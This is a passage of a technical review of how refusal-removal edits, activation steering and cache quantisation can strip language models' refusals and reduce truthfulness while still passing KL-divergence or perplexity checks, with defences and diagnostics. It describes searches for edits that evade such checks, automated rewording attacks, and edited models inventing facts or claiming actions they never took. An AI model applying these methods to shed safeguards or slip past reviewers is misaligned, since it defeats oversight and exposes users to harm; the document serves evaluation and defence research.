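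For each combination of model and method, an automated search tried 100 edits. From those with a first-token KL divergence of at most 0.1 on harmless prompts, Young kept the edit with the fewest refusals on a development set. The 42 edited models then answered 972 harmful prompts not used in the search, and an automatic judge labelled each response. The table gives the share of these prompts that each original model refused, followed by the lowest and highest shares among its edited versions.

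| Model | Original | Lowest after an edit | Highest after an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.8% | 3.9% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 14.0% | 74.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3% | 26.6% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3% | 0.6% | 90.1% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 83.2% | 3.6% | 33.5% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1% | 10.8% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-Small-2409 | 55.7% | 3.7% | 32.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73.6% | 4.0% | 28.5% |
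| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 4.7% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.5% | 18.0% | 73.8% |

The lowest and highest refusal rates, 0.6% and 90.1%, both come from edits to Gemma-4-31B. The edit behind the 0.6% met the limit during the search, but the saved model had a divergence of 0.107 when Young measured it again. Excluding that edit, the lowest rate in the table is 3.6%. The edit behind the 90.1% failed. With that method, the search found no edit that brought refusals on the development set below 98% at a divergence under 3 nats, 30 times the limit. An edit can therefore have a divergence below 0.1 whether it removes almost all refusals or none.

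The limit did restrain the search. In 23 of the 32 searches on the larger models, at least one edit above the limit had fewer refusals on the development set than the edit Young selected. A stricter limit might therefore preserve more refusals, though how many would depend on the model and the method. Editors can also reach lower refusal rates than those in the table. Young tested eight edited models published by others, and four of them refused less often than Young's best edit of the same original model. One of these, a version of Olmo-3.1-32B, refused 0.7% of the prompts, compared with 10.8% for Young's best edit.

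The individual rates are uncertain because Young ran most searches only once and no human checked the judge's labels. Repeating the search on the two smallest models changed one rate by 25 points. But errors of that size can't account for a range of nearly 90 points. Not every non-refusal is harmful. For the larger edited models, a second classifier found harmful content in 75.1% of the responses the first judge had not labelled as refusals.

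Young also tested 350 harmless prompts from safety benchmarks and found significantly fewer false refusals in 41 of the 42 edited models, all except the failed edit of Gemma-4-31B. This is a change in disposition, even if many users would welcome it, and edits that caused it had passed a divergence limit measured on other harmless prompts.

### Refusal lost as a side effect

The edits described so far were all meant to remove refusals. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied edits by developers who had other aims. They steered three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by adding a vector to the activations during use. One vector made the models more likely to answer ordinary requests, and the other made them write their output in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Both vectors were derived only from harmless examples.

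Steering cut Gemma 7B's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1% and raised its share of valid JSON output from 69% to 81%. The other two models also improved on both measures, but all three became easier to misuse. Xiong and colleagues sent them 400 harmful requests, first as written and then through automated attacks that reword a request until the model complies. On the steered models, the attacks' success rate rose to more than 80%, and in some cases to nearly 99%.

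These attacks amplify small changes because they try many wordings. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success on the original model and a 5% chance on the edited one, independently of the others. Over 50 attempts, the attacker has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once on the original model and a 92% chance on the edited one. A shift from 1% to 5% requires a divergence of only 0.025 nats on the harmful prompt. A check on harmful prompts with a limit of 0.1 nats could therefore pass an edit that makes a persistent attacker more than twice as likely to succeed.

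Xiong and colleagues argue that steering shifts the model's internal representation of a harmful request towards that of a harmless one. The steered model diverged from the original mostly in the first few tokens of the response, where typical refusal openings became less likely. Once a response has begun as an answer, the model tends to complete it.

This fits evidence that safety training acts mainly on the opening of a response, a finding Shi and colleagues credit to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025). It would explain why users can often get a model to comply by writing the first words of its answer, and why further training removes refusals so easily. Arditi and colleagues' refusal measure relies on a similar pattern. Each model family opened its refusals with so few distinct tokens that the probability of one or two of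 them was enough to predict whether a model would refuse.

If refusal depends mainly on the opening of a response, measuring the first token on harmful prompts is a reasonable way to look for a loss of refusal. But this measurement can still miss the loss. In one example from Arditi and colleagues, the edited Qwen 72B first said it could not help with an illegal request and then outlined the steps anyway.

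The steering results don't show that these edits would have passed a divergence check on ordinary prompts. A vector that makes the model answer in JSON changes how its ordinary responses begin, so it may well produce a large divergence on those prompts. But the developer would expect that divergence and could easily attribute all of it to the new format.

### Whether the check failed

One could object that the divergence checks in these studies didn't fail when they passed a change in refusal, because their users intended that change. Arditi and colleagues meant to remove refusals and used the filter to protect everything else. Wang and colleagues state that they applied theirs "to maintain the model's general performance". The filter mostly succeeded in this respect, as the models that Arditi and colleagues edited lost less than 1% on average on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

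This correctly describes the researchers' aims, but it also means that the check tests for something other than unchanged dispositions. The reviewer of the Qwen model needs to know what else changed, and can't learn that from the developer's intentions. Xiong and colleagues' steering vectors were meant to improve helpfulness or formatting, but they also weakened refusal. In the study by Arditi and colleagues, scores on a truthfulness benchmark fell for all 13 models, although nobody had set out to change truthfulness.

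The filter did not fully protect even capability. Qwen 7B passed it with a divergence of 0.069 and still lost 6.3 percentage points on a school mathematics test. Young likewise found that first-token KL divergence on harmless prompts did not predict how much capability an edited model lost.

### Defences measured against a divergence budget

A developer could try to train a model so that no edit within a given divergence budget can remove most of its refusals. An edited version within that budget would then probably still refuse. *Bait-and-Recover* (2026) describes a defence of this kind. It alters the weights in one layer to distort the signal an editor would use to estimate the refusal direction, and changes the next layer to undo most of the distortion before it reaches the output. The model should then behave normally, while the editor removes the wrong direction.

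The test used four models with between 1 and 12 billion parameters and an automated search for edits that kept KL divergence on harmless prompts to at most 0.10. The lowest refusal rate found for each model averaged 16.25% without the defence and 71.75% with it. How much refusal an edit could remove within the same divergence limit therefore depended on how the developer had prepared the weights.

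The defence is also an edit, and its developers monitor KL divergence on general prompts to keep the defended model close to the original. Here too, divergence is low even though the model's internals change substantially, but this change is meant to protect refusals.

The protection is only partial, because at the average minimum refusal rate of 71.75%, an edited model still fails to refuse more than a quarter of harmful prompts. The result also assumes that the editor uses one search tool and its standard way of estimating the refusal direction. Someone who estimates the direction differently might avoid the distortion, and the method in Young's study that estimates no direction might not be affected by it. Young therefore recommends also testing defences of the refusal direction against that kind of method.

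Young's review of other defences shows how much their results depend on the attack. One approach trains a model to spread its refusals over more of the response, which addresses the weakness that Qi and colleagues identified. In models trained this way, removing the refusal direction lowered refusal by at most 10%, compared with 70–80% in undefended models. Defences designed to resist harmful fine-tuning did much worse against a similar edit. An attacker who tried 96 versions and kept the best succeeded in 79–98% of cases, compared with 99% without any defence. A low divergence is therefore evidence of intact refusals only for the kinds of edit the developer has tested the defence against.

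## Truthfulness after refusal is removed

Truthfulness tests a divergence check more strictly than refusal does, because a developer who removes refusals can't explain a rise in false answers as the intended change.

Most of the evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that each have a popular but false answer. For example, swallowed chewing gum passes through the digestive system, but many people believe it takes seven years to digest. In the multiple-choice versions, the tester computes the probability the model assigns to each listed answer, rather than having the model write one. The score measures how far these probabilities favour the true answers.

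### Scores before and after the edit

Arditi and colleagues ran four benchmarks on their edited models, and scores fell consistently only on TruthfulQA. Three later papers also report falls. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) removed refusal directions from seven models. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) did the same with two models while comparing several ways to make a model comply with harmful requests. *Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport* (Nanfack, Belilovsky and Dohmatob, 2026) instead reshaped models' activations on harmful prompts so that they were distributed like those on harmless prompts.

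| Study | Model | Original (%) | Edited (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Gemma 7B | 47.1 | 44.7 | −2.4 |
| Arditi and colleagues | Yi 34B | 55.4 | 51.9 | −3.5 |
| Arditi and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | 52.8 | 51.8 | −1.0 |
| Arditi and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | 61.8 | 59.5 | −2.3 |
| Arditi and colleagues | Qwen 72B | 56.4 | 55.0 | −1.4 |
| Wollschläger and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | −8.0 |
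| Wollschläger and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | −8.3 |
| Wollschläger and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | −4.1 |
| Wollschläger and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | −3.6 |
| Wollschläger and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | −3.0 |
| Wollschläger and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | −4.4 |
| Wollschläger and colleagues | Qwen2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | −7.5 |
| Kabir and Tiganj | Qwen2.5 7B | 62.9 | 60.2 | −2.7 |
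| Kabir and Tiganj | Llama 3.1 8B | 55.0 | 50.8 | −4.2 |
| Nanfack and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | 44.0 | 41.8 | −2.2 |

A fall of one or two points on a single model could be chance, but all 15 edits lowered the TruthfulQA score. General ability usually changed less. For the five models from Arditi and colleagues, scores on the other three benchmarks moved by at most 1.5 points, sometimes upwards. The edit by Nanfack and colleagues, however, lowered their model's score on school mathematics from 28.0% to 21.4%, so the model's loss on TruthfulQA may be part of a broader decline. Its perplexity on general text rose only from 8.01 to 8.41.

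Scores also fell on ToxiGen, a benchmark of hateful statements that, like TruthfulQA, tests social or moral judgement. Kabir and Tiganj found that their edited Qwen model dropped from 83.4% to 68.4% on ToxiGen, although its mathematics score rose slightly.

Divergence doesn't determine how far a model's TruthfulQA score falls. Qwen 72B and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that the reviewer has to assess both had a divergence of 0.034 nats. Qwen 72B lost 1.4 points, but the smaller model lost more than four times as much, falling from 58.4% to 52.2%, according to an earlier forum post about it.

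The earlier post also compared this edit with a popular download of the same model, whose makers chose the direction by a rule of thumb, without a divergence filter. The unfiltered version scored 51.3%, less than a point below the filtered one. The post's author had expected the filter to prevent about three quarters of the loss, but it prevented about an eighth. The comparison covers only one model and one pair of edits, but it suggests that screening on harmless prompts does little to protect truthfulness.

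Wollschläger and colleagues had more success with a stronger constraint. They trained a refusal direction instead of computing it from average activations, and penalised KL divergence from the original model on harmless prompts, measured over a short response rather than only its first token. These directions reduced the average drop in TruthfulQA score from 5.6 to 3.1 points, though the score still fell on all seven models, by 1.8 to 4.4 points. Keeping the model close to the original on harmless prompts may therefore help, but the trained directions could also be better for other reasons.

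### Lost knowledge or changed answers

The forum post that introduced the Qwen case, published in July 2026, used a linear probe to find out whether the edit had erased knowledge or only changed the answers. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. Each statement, such as "Lisbon is in Portugal" or "Lisbon is in Spain", produces an activation vector *h*. The probe computes the score

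$$s(h)=w\cdot h+b$$

and classifies the statement as true if the score is positive. The researcher fits the weights *w* and the constant *b* on labelled statements, then tests the probe on others. If it does much better than chance, the activations contain information that distinguishes true statements from false ones.

To measure the model's answers, the post paired the best true answer to each question with the best false one and recorded whether the model assigned a higher probability to the true one. It used the 790 questions with a suitable pair. After refusal was removed from the Qwen model, the probe's accuracy hardly changed, going from 0.873 to 0.867. The share of questions on which the model assigned a higher probability to the true answer fell from 0.499 to 0.463, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

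The post concludes that the model still knows the truth but says it less often. The figures support a weaker version of this, because most of the gap between the probe's accuracy and that of the model's own choices existed before the edit. The gap was 37 percentage points before the edit and 40 after it.

A steady probe accuracy is also weaker evidence than it may appear. If the removed direction is *r*, a vector of length one, the probe's score after the edit becomes

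$$s(h')=s(h)-(w\cdot r)(r\cdot h)$$

If *w* and *r* are at right angles, the score doesn't change. If they overlap, a researcher who trains a new probe on the edited model can still use thousands of other dimensions. The accuracy should therefore stay about the same unless the information lay almost entirely along the removed direction. This makes a wholesale loss of knowledge unlikely, but it doesn't show that the rest of the model can use the information as well as before.

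A probe trained on TruthfulQA answers might detect their wording as well as their truth, because the true and false answers differ in style. On the multiple-choice version, always choosing the shortest answer is right about 65% of the time. The post describes a check of whether wording explained the change in the model's choices, but no such check for the probe.

### Answers in the model's own words

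Users rarely ask a model to choose between two given answers, so in a second experiment the original and edited versions of three models answered all 790 questions in their own words, with greedy decoding. The author wrote the predictions and analysis plan in advance. A language model judged each answer without being told which version had produced it, and an answer counted as false only if a second, stronger model also judged that it asserted something untrue.

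The Qwen model asserted at least one falsehood on 18.6% of questions before the edit and 30.6% after it. The edit turned 115 truthful answers into false ones and 20 false answers into truthful ones. The rate of falsehoods rose from 42.2% to 47.7% for Llama 3.1 8B but did not rise for Gemma 2 9B, which went from 31.5% to 30.8%. The author had named Gemma as the control in advance because its choices between paired answers had not shifted significantly.

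This is the most direct evidence that a low-divergence edit can make a model less truthful, but it comes from the unreviewed post that LessWrong's screening rejected. The author edited each model only once. Both judges belong to the same model family and may make the same mistakes, and they agreed only moderately with human labels on a blind sample. Mislabelled answers affect the absolute rates more than the comparison between two versions of a model, because the same judges assessed both.

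The author also never computed KL divergence on the TruthfulQA questions themselves, which is the measurement most relevant to a divergence check. The author argues that the divergence would have been small there too, because the model was almost undecided between the true and false answers. Nearly tied answers can swap places at a small divergence. But the starting score of 0.499 doesn't show that the answers were nearly tied, because a model that prefers the true answer to half of the questions could be confident about every one of them.

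Other figures in the post suggest the divergence may not have been small. The author defined a truth margin for each question as the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the false one, averaged per token. On the Qwen model, the margin fell by an average of 0.113 nats per token. If both answers are ten tokens long, this divides the odds of the true answer over the false one by about three.

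The check missed the change because the tester ran it on prompts other than the truth questions. The experiment doesn't show that a check on those questions would also have missed it.

### Other explanations for the fall

In TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice format, several false options often mean nearly the same thing, so the odd one out tends to be correct. The post cites an analysis in which tricks of this kind reached about two-thirds accuracy without using the question. An edited model could therefore score lower only because it responds differently to such patterns. Pairing one true answer with one false answer removes the clusters of similar options, and scores still fell on Qwen and, under most scoring methods, on Llama. The post found no significant fall on Gemma 2 9B or Yi 1.5 9B.

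The result for Gemma conflicts with that of Wollschläger and colleagues, who found that the same model lost 8.3 points, the largest loss in the table. The original format may have exaggerated their figure. The two teams also edited the model separately, which may explain some of the difference, since different edits of one model can have different effects. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, lost 4.4 points in one study and 2.7 in another. Scoring the same edited Gemma under both formats would show how much the format matters.

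A preference for fluent text might also explain the fall. Popular falsehoods are often crisper, more familiar and less technical than the true answers, so an edit that made the model favour fluent text would make it choose more falsehoods, even if it had no effect specific to truth. The post tested this by regressing the change in each question's truth margin on the differences between the false and true answers in fluency (as scored by an older language model), word frequency and length. If these differences explained the fall, the estimated change for answers that matched on all three would be close to zero. It was −0.120 nats per token for Qwen and −0.083 for Llama, compared with −0.113 and −0.082 before the adjustment.

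The regression coefficients make it even less likely that the edit shifted the Qwen model toward fluent text. Such a shift should have reduced the model's margin most on questions where the false answer was more fluent than the true one. The coefficient has the opposite sign, so the margin fell less on those questions. However, the three measures don't fully capture how familiar a claim is, and a shift toward familiar claims would be hard to distinguish from a shift toward popular falsehoods.

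The post's results don't fit another possible explanation, that the edit made the model less certain. The post reports that the entropy of the generated text stayed within a few percent of the original, and that truth margins moved towards the false answers by a roughly constant amount. Greater uncertainty would have pulled the margins towards zero from both sides, weakening the model's preference for false answers as well as true ones. It would also have made unlikely answers more common under sampling, but the free answers used greedy decoding.

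### Less caution

The edit may have made the model less cautious rather than less honest, and this is the hardest alternative to exclude. Arditi and colleagues suggest a link with refusal, because TruthfulQA includes categories such as misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. They also note that scores fell in an earlier study after fine-tuning removed a model's safety training.

In the free answers, much of the increase on Qwen came from invented details added to otherwise correct answers. When asked who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the original model answered that the tune has no recorded composer, while the edited model confidently named one. Such a model may simply be more likely to give an answer when it lacks the information.

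Longer or more detailed answers would raise the measured rate even if each claim were as reliable as before, because one false claim makes the whole answer count as false. If each claim independently had a 2% chance of being false, an answer with ten claims would contain a falsehood 18% of the time, and an answer with 18 claims would contain one 30% of the time. These are almost exactly the rates for the original and edited Qwen models. The post doesn't report the number of claims per answer, so a reader can't tell how much of the increase comes from longer or more detailed answers.

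Outright refusals are probably too rare on TruthfulQA to explain a rise of 12 points. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) counted refusal phrases in several models' answers and found 184 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model across 14,000 TruthfulQA prompts, just over 1%. If reduced caution explains the result on Qwen, it must mainly change how the model answers, not how often it refuses.

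Kabir and Tiganj tested caution more directly by asking models about things that don't exist and recording how often they accepted the premise and made up information. Removing the refusal direction raised this rate from 60.8% to 75.5% on Qwen2.5 7B, as one would expect if the edit reduced caution. But it lowered the rate from 16.0% to 12.5% on Llama 3.1 8B, even though Llama's TruthfulQA score fell more than Qwen's. Reduced caution may therefore explain the drop in TruthfulQA score for Qwen but not for Llama.

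A model that invents a composer misinforms its user whether it has become dishonest or careless, so either explanation should concern a reviewer deciding whether to release it. The distinction matters for fixing the problem, because a developer could address careless answers by training the model to admit ignorance.

### What a test of honesty would add

TruthfulQA alone can't show that a model is dishonest, because a model that repeats the myth about chewing gum gets the same score whether or not it believes it. Ren and colleagues' definition of a lie also requires an intention that the listener accept the statement as true, and TruthfulQA gives the model no reason to mislead anyone. They note that scores also depend on model size, at first falling as larger models repeated more misconceptions and later rising with scale.

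The MASK benchmark compares the model's statement under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. To check that those answers are stable, the tester asks about each fact three times, and adds two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the replies disagree, the model counts as having no belief about that fact. The tester records honest statements, lies, and cases in which the model avoided a clear statement. On 150 examples, the automatic procedure agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time.

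To use this procedure on an edited model, the tester would have to find out what the model believes both before and after the edit, because the edit may have changed a belief without making the model more likely to contradict its beliefs. The procedure relies only on the model's replies, so the tester doesn't have to assume, as with a probe, that the model uses the information a classifier finds in its activations.

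Removing refusals could distort the usual MASK score, however. The score is one minus the share of examples on which the model lies, so a refusal counts as not lying. Suppose a model is honest on 40% of examples, lies on 25% and avoids a clear statement on 35%. If an edit reduces avoidance to 10%, with honesty rising to 55% and lies to 35%, the score falls from 75% to 65%. But the share of lies among clear statements barely changes, from 38% to 39%. The tester should report all three outcomes so that readers can see whether the model has become more prone to lying when it answers or is just refusing less.

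The kind of pressure also matters. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds in the benchmark. Some prompts test whether a model will misstate a well-documented fact or stand by a falsehood it told earlier. Others ask it to write disinformation or continue a draft that contains falsehoods. An edited model will probably write disinformation more readily, because it used to refuse such requests. An increase in lies about well-documented facts would be better evidence that its honesty had changed.

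Ren and colleagues found that some edits to a model's internal representations partly improve its honesty on MASK, so the benchmark can detect the effect of an edit. None of the refusal-removal studies described here used MASK or a similar test. The evidence so far shows that removing refusal can make models less truthful, but not that it makes them dishonest.

### Whether refusal and truth share a direction

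The forum post suggests a geometric explanation. If the refusal direction points partly the same way as the direction that separates true from false statements, removing the first also removes part of the second. If their cosine similarity is *c*, ablation removes a share *c*² of the truth direction's squared length. That share is 1% for a similarity of 0.1 and 25% for a similarity of 0.5. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016, so even a modest overlap could be larger than chance would typically produce.

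This would explain why some models lose truthfulness and others don't. If it is right, the overlap should be greatest in the Qwen model, smaller in Llama and close to zero in Gemma, which is easy to test. The post's author knew of no direct measurement, and the related studies described here don't include one.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines a closely related question, which is what probes detect when they predict that a model will fail to answer a factual question correctly. The training labels combined wrong answers with refusals, so the probes might have been detecting refusal instead of error. Leaving out the refusals reduced the Llama probe's advantage over a prediction from the prompt alone by only about 17%, so most of what it detected was the difference between right and wrong answers. According to the paper, refusal is a better explanation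 for Qwen3, but that model refused too rarely on these questions for a firm test.

Comparing different kinds of refusal also helps show whether removing safety refusals would reduce caution in general. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares the direction that separates refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones with the direction that separates refused from answered harmless requests. Their similarity was only about 0.1 in one comparison and 0.39 in another. The paper concludes that the first direction is specific to harm and not a general axis of refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals due to missing knowledge with safety refusals, using 213 matched sets of prompts. At every layer, the activations for the two kinds of refusal were less similar to each other than those for the matching control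 prompts. Neither result includes a truth direction or rules out some shared component.

Even a measured similarity of zero between the refusal and truth directions would not guarantee that removing refusals leaves truthfulness unchanged. Wollschläger and colleagues found that editing one of two directions can affect the other even when they are at right angles, because later layers combine them in non-linear ways. To test the effect on truthfulness directly, a researcher could remove the refusal direction but restore any part it shares with the truth direction, then check whether the false answers disappear.

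### Models trained to comply

Training that aims only at compliance can have similar side effects. According to the forum post, *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, by Khursheed, Sosis and Roger, found that training models only to be helpful worsens their behaviour well beyond refusal. Kabir and Tiganj allow a closer comparison because, besides editing out the refusal direction, they trained the same two models to comply with harmful requests. They trained one version to imitate harmful answers and rewarded another for complying. The table shows TruthfulQA scores and how often each version made up information about things that don't exist.

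| Version | Qwen2.5 7B: TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5 7B: made up information | Llama 3.1 8B: TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 8B: made up information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.9% | 60.8% | 55.0% | 16.0% |
| Refusal direction removed | 60.2% | 75.5% | 50.8% | 12.5% |
| Rewarded for complying | 60.0% | 98.8% | 45.0% | 97.0% |
| Imitated harmful answers | 45.9% | 96.8% | 41.4% | 98.3% |

Rewarding Qwen for compliance and removing its refusal direction had almost the same effect on its TruthfulQA score, but the rewarded version made up information almost every time. A reviewer who relied on TruthfulQA alone would have missed this difference. The rewarded models also claimed to have carried out actions they could not perform, such as tasks requiring external tools. They still recognised harmful requests when asked to judge them, much as the edited model in the forum post still represented the difference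 between true and false statements.

Kabir and Tiganj then rewarded these models for admitting that they couldn't complete a request. The rate of made-up information fell from 98.8% to 78.8% on Qwen and from 97.0% to 2.0% on Llama, below the original Llama model's rate. Compliance with harmful requests changed much less, from 74.4% to 73.6% on Qwen and from 80.7% to 75.6% on Llama. In at least some models, a developer can therefore repair this form of untruthfulness without restoring refusals. Kabir and Tiganj didn't repeat the training runs, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

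Kabir and Tiganj measured how far each version had moved from the original by comparing internal activations on harmful prompts rather than output probabilities, so their results can't show whether any version would have passed a divergence check. But similarity to the original can mislead in the same way when it is measured inside the model. The version rewarded for complying had the activations closest to the original's, yet it made up information in at least 97% of cases on both models.

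## Compression that leaves the usual metrics almost unchanged

A developer who compresses a model wants the same model in less memory, so any change in its refusals is an accident. Most compression relies on quantisation. A 4-bit format, for example, rounds each weight to one of 16 values, and each group of neighbouring weights shares a scale that sets the distance between those values.

Operators also quantise the key-value cache. While a model writes a response, it stores a key vector and a value vector for each earlier token at every layer to avoid computing them again. The keys determine how much each earlier token counts, and the values hold the information the model takes from it. In long conversations this cache takes up most of the memory. Quantising it doesn't change the weights, but it adds rounding error to the activations every time the model runs.

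### Refusals lost through a compressed cache

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) tested eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Its 1,894 prompts included harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and tests of instruction following. Its main measure is the share of prompts refused by the original model that the model complied with once its cache was compressed.

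With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B's perplexity was only 1.03 times the original, but the model complied with 50 (15.2%) of the 328 harmful requests it had previously refused. With a 3-bit cache, Llama-3.1 8B's perplexity rose to 31.0, but it lost only 1.7% of its refusals. Qwen2.5 7B did badly on both measures, with perplexity 1,803 times the original at 6 bits and 90.3% of its refusals lost at 4 bits. Any ordinary test would have detected the damage to Qwen, since its instruction-following score fell from 69.5% to 16.8% at 6 bits. A tester who relied on perplexity would have correctly rejected Qwen, but would have passed Mistral and probably rejected Llama.

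No single precision was safe for every model. Gemma 2 9B lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits. Losses also differed between formats with the same number of bits. In vLLM, a program for serving models to many users, Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals with one standard 8-bit format and 7.1% with another. It lost 0.2% in the researchers' own simulation of an 8-bit cache.

The automatic judge's labels appear sound. Two people labelled 200 responses without knowing which model had produced them, and using their labels instead changed the results by at most two percentage points. However, the measure counts only changes from refusal to compliance. The original Mistral complied with 192 of the 520 requests in this test, and some of those responses may have become refusals, so the net loss of refusals may be smaller than the 50 flips counted. The loss also depended on the system prompt.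 Mistral lost only 0.6% of its refusals at 4 bits when given a system prompt with instructions to refuse harmful requests.

Perplexity is also a weaker check than KL divergence. A ratio of 1.03 means the log-probability of the actual next token fell by an average of 0.03 nats. If the original model had written the test text by sampling, this would be an estimate of the KL divergence. On any other text, gains on some tokens can cancel losses on others, so Mistral's KL divergence could have been well above 0.03. The perplexity figure therefore doesn't show that Mistral would have passed a KL check.

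### Why refusal might be more exposed to noise

Xu and colleagues explain the gap between perplexity and refusal geometrically. Perplexity reflects the whole space of activations, so damage confined to a few directions hardly affects it. Refusal depends on only a few directions, as the work on directional ablation found. If those directions carry a weak signal, rounding error can overwhelm them while most of the space stays readable. The paper expresses this as an energy ratio:

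$$\alpha=\frac{\lVert \Pi_S h\rVert^2/|S|}{\lVert h\rVert^2/d}$$

Here *h* is an activation vector with *d* dimensions, *S* is the set of directions on which refusal depends, |*S*| is the number of those directions, and Π<sub>S</sub>*h* is the part of *h* that lies along them. Energy means squared length, so α compares the average energy per refusal direction with the average over all directions.

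Suppose rounding adds noise of variance σ² in every direction. The signal-to-noise ratio is then ‖h‖²/(dσ²) for the whole space and ‖Π<sub>S</sub>h‖²/(|S|σ²) for the refusal directions. Dividing the second by the first gives α. If α is 0.01 and the overall ratio is 1,000, the ratio for the refusal directions is 10.

This relation is exact if the noise is even, but it holds for any α, so it doesn't determine how large α is. If refusal directions carry far less energy than average, as the paper supposes, an α between 0.001 and 0.01 would account for a 100- to 1,000-fold gap in vulnerability. That range fits the observed gap but doesn't follow from the derivation.

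This condition is also hard to meet. A random direction has an α of about 1, so the refusal directions would have to carry 100 to 1,000 times less energy than random ones. Arditi and colleagues found that activations on harmful prompts aligned strongly with the refusal direction, which suggests an α above 1. However, they measured the activations passed between layers, and the energy in the cached keys and values could be distributed differently.

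The other half of the explanation concerns channels, the individual numbers that make up a key or value vector. A few outlier channels vary over a much wider range than the rest. If all channels share one scale, the widest channel sets the step size for all of them. At 4 bits there are 15 steps, so if the widest channel spans 30 units, each step is 2 units, and a channel that spans 3 units gets only about two levels. With its own scale, the narrow channel would have steps of 0.2 units. Its squared rounding error would fall by 99%, because that error grows with the square of the step size.

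Xu and colleagues prove the general version. If *R* is the range of the widest channel and *R<sub>c</sub>* the range of channel *c*, giving each channel its own scale removes the following share of the squared error in the channels that matter for refusal:

$$1-\frac{\text{mean of } R_c^2 \text{ over those channels}}{R^2}$$

The share is close to 1 if refusal depends on narrow channels and close to 0 if it depends on the outliers themselves. The proof assumes that rounding error is spread evenly within each step, which requires many levels. This assumption is least accurate for narrow channels at low precision, where the formula predicts the greatest benefit. The result covers only error in the cache, so how much error turns a refusal into compliance has to be measured experimentally.

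### What the diagnostic recovered

The proposed diagnostic counts refusals instead of measuring squared error. The operator first quantises one layer at a time to find the layer whose compression causes the most flips. They then compress that layer twice, once with a shared scale and once with a separate scale for each channel, and calculate what share of the flips the separate scales prevent. This second step usually takes 20 prompts. If the share is high, the suggested fix is to give small groups of channels their own scale throughout the model; if it is low, the most vulnerable layers are kept at 16 bits instead. The choice also depends on how many layers are vulnerable.

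The table shows the share of refusals that six of the models lost before and after the remedy.

| Model | Cache precision | Remedy | Lost before | Lost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 bits | Some layers at 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 bits | Smaller groups | 91.8% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 3 bits | Smaller groups | 51.6% | 7.6% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 3 bits | Smaller groups | 19.9% | 5.4% |
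| Mixtral 8x7B | 4 bits | Smaller groups | 10.2% | 4.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 bits | Smaller groups | 15.2% | 7.3% |

Across the eight models with substantial losses, the remedies prevented between 52.0% and 97.8% of the flips. Mistral, whose loss did not show up in perplexity, improved least and still lost 7.3% of its refusals.

The diagnostic predicts whether a remedy will help better than it predicts how much. Xu and colleagues also tried a production method that gives each key channel its own scale. At 2 bits, it prevented only 22.1% of DeepSeek's flips, although separate scales had prevented 87.5% in the diagnostic. The method helped Qwen just as much, even though Qwen's diagnostic value was only 54.5%. These results support the idea that shared scales damage refusal in some models, but they don't confirm the energy ratio. To run the diagnostic, the operator also has to send the compressed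 model harmful requests and count its refusals, which a divergence check on ordinary text doesn't include.

### Rounding error and random error of the same size

When a quantised model loses refusals, the cause might be the particular rounding error or any disturbance of that size. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared 4-bit weights with matched random perturbations in three chat models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. In the forced-start setting, Kaya supplied the opening of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and recorded whether the model continued it. In the free-start setting, the models answered 400 prompts written to get around refusals, with no opening supplied.

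Kaya first measured how much the labels changed under an edit that should make no difference, storing the weights at 8 bits. This left the likelihood of reference text almost unchanged, but it changed the judge's label on 3.0% to 10.1% of the forced-start prompts. Labels changed in both directions, and no model's overall rate moved significantly. A changed label on one prompt is therefore weak evidence of a change in disposition, so Kaya compared overall rates on the same prompts.

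Two shifts at 4 bits exceeded this background, in opposite directions. In the forced start, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0% before compression. Kaya's own labels on a sample of pairs gave a rise of 19.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The interval excludes zero but is wide, so the size of the rise is uncertain. In the free start, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of prompts, down from 45.0%. It also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the same style, up from 9.5%, so better recognition of harm doesn't fully explain the drop in compliance. Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either setting.

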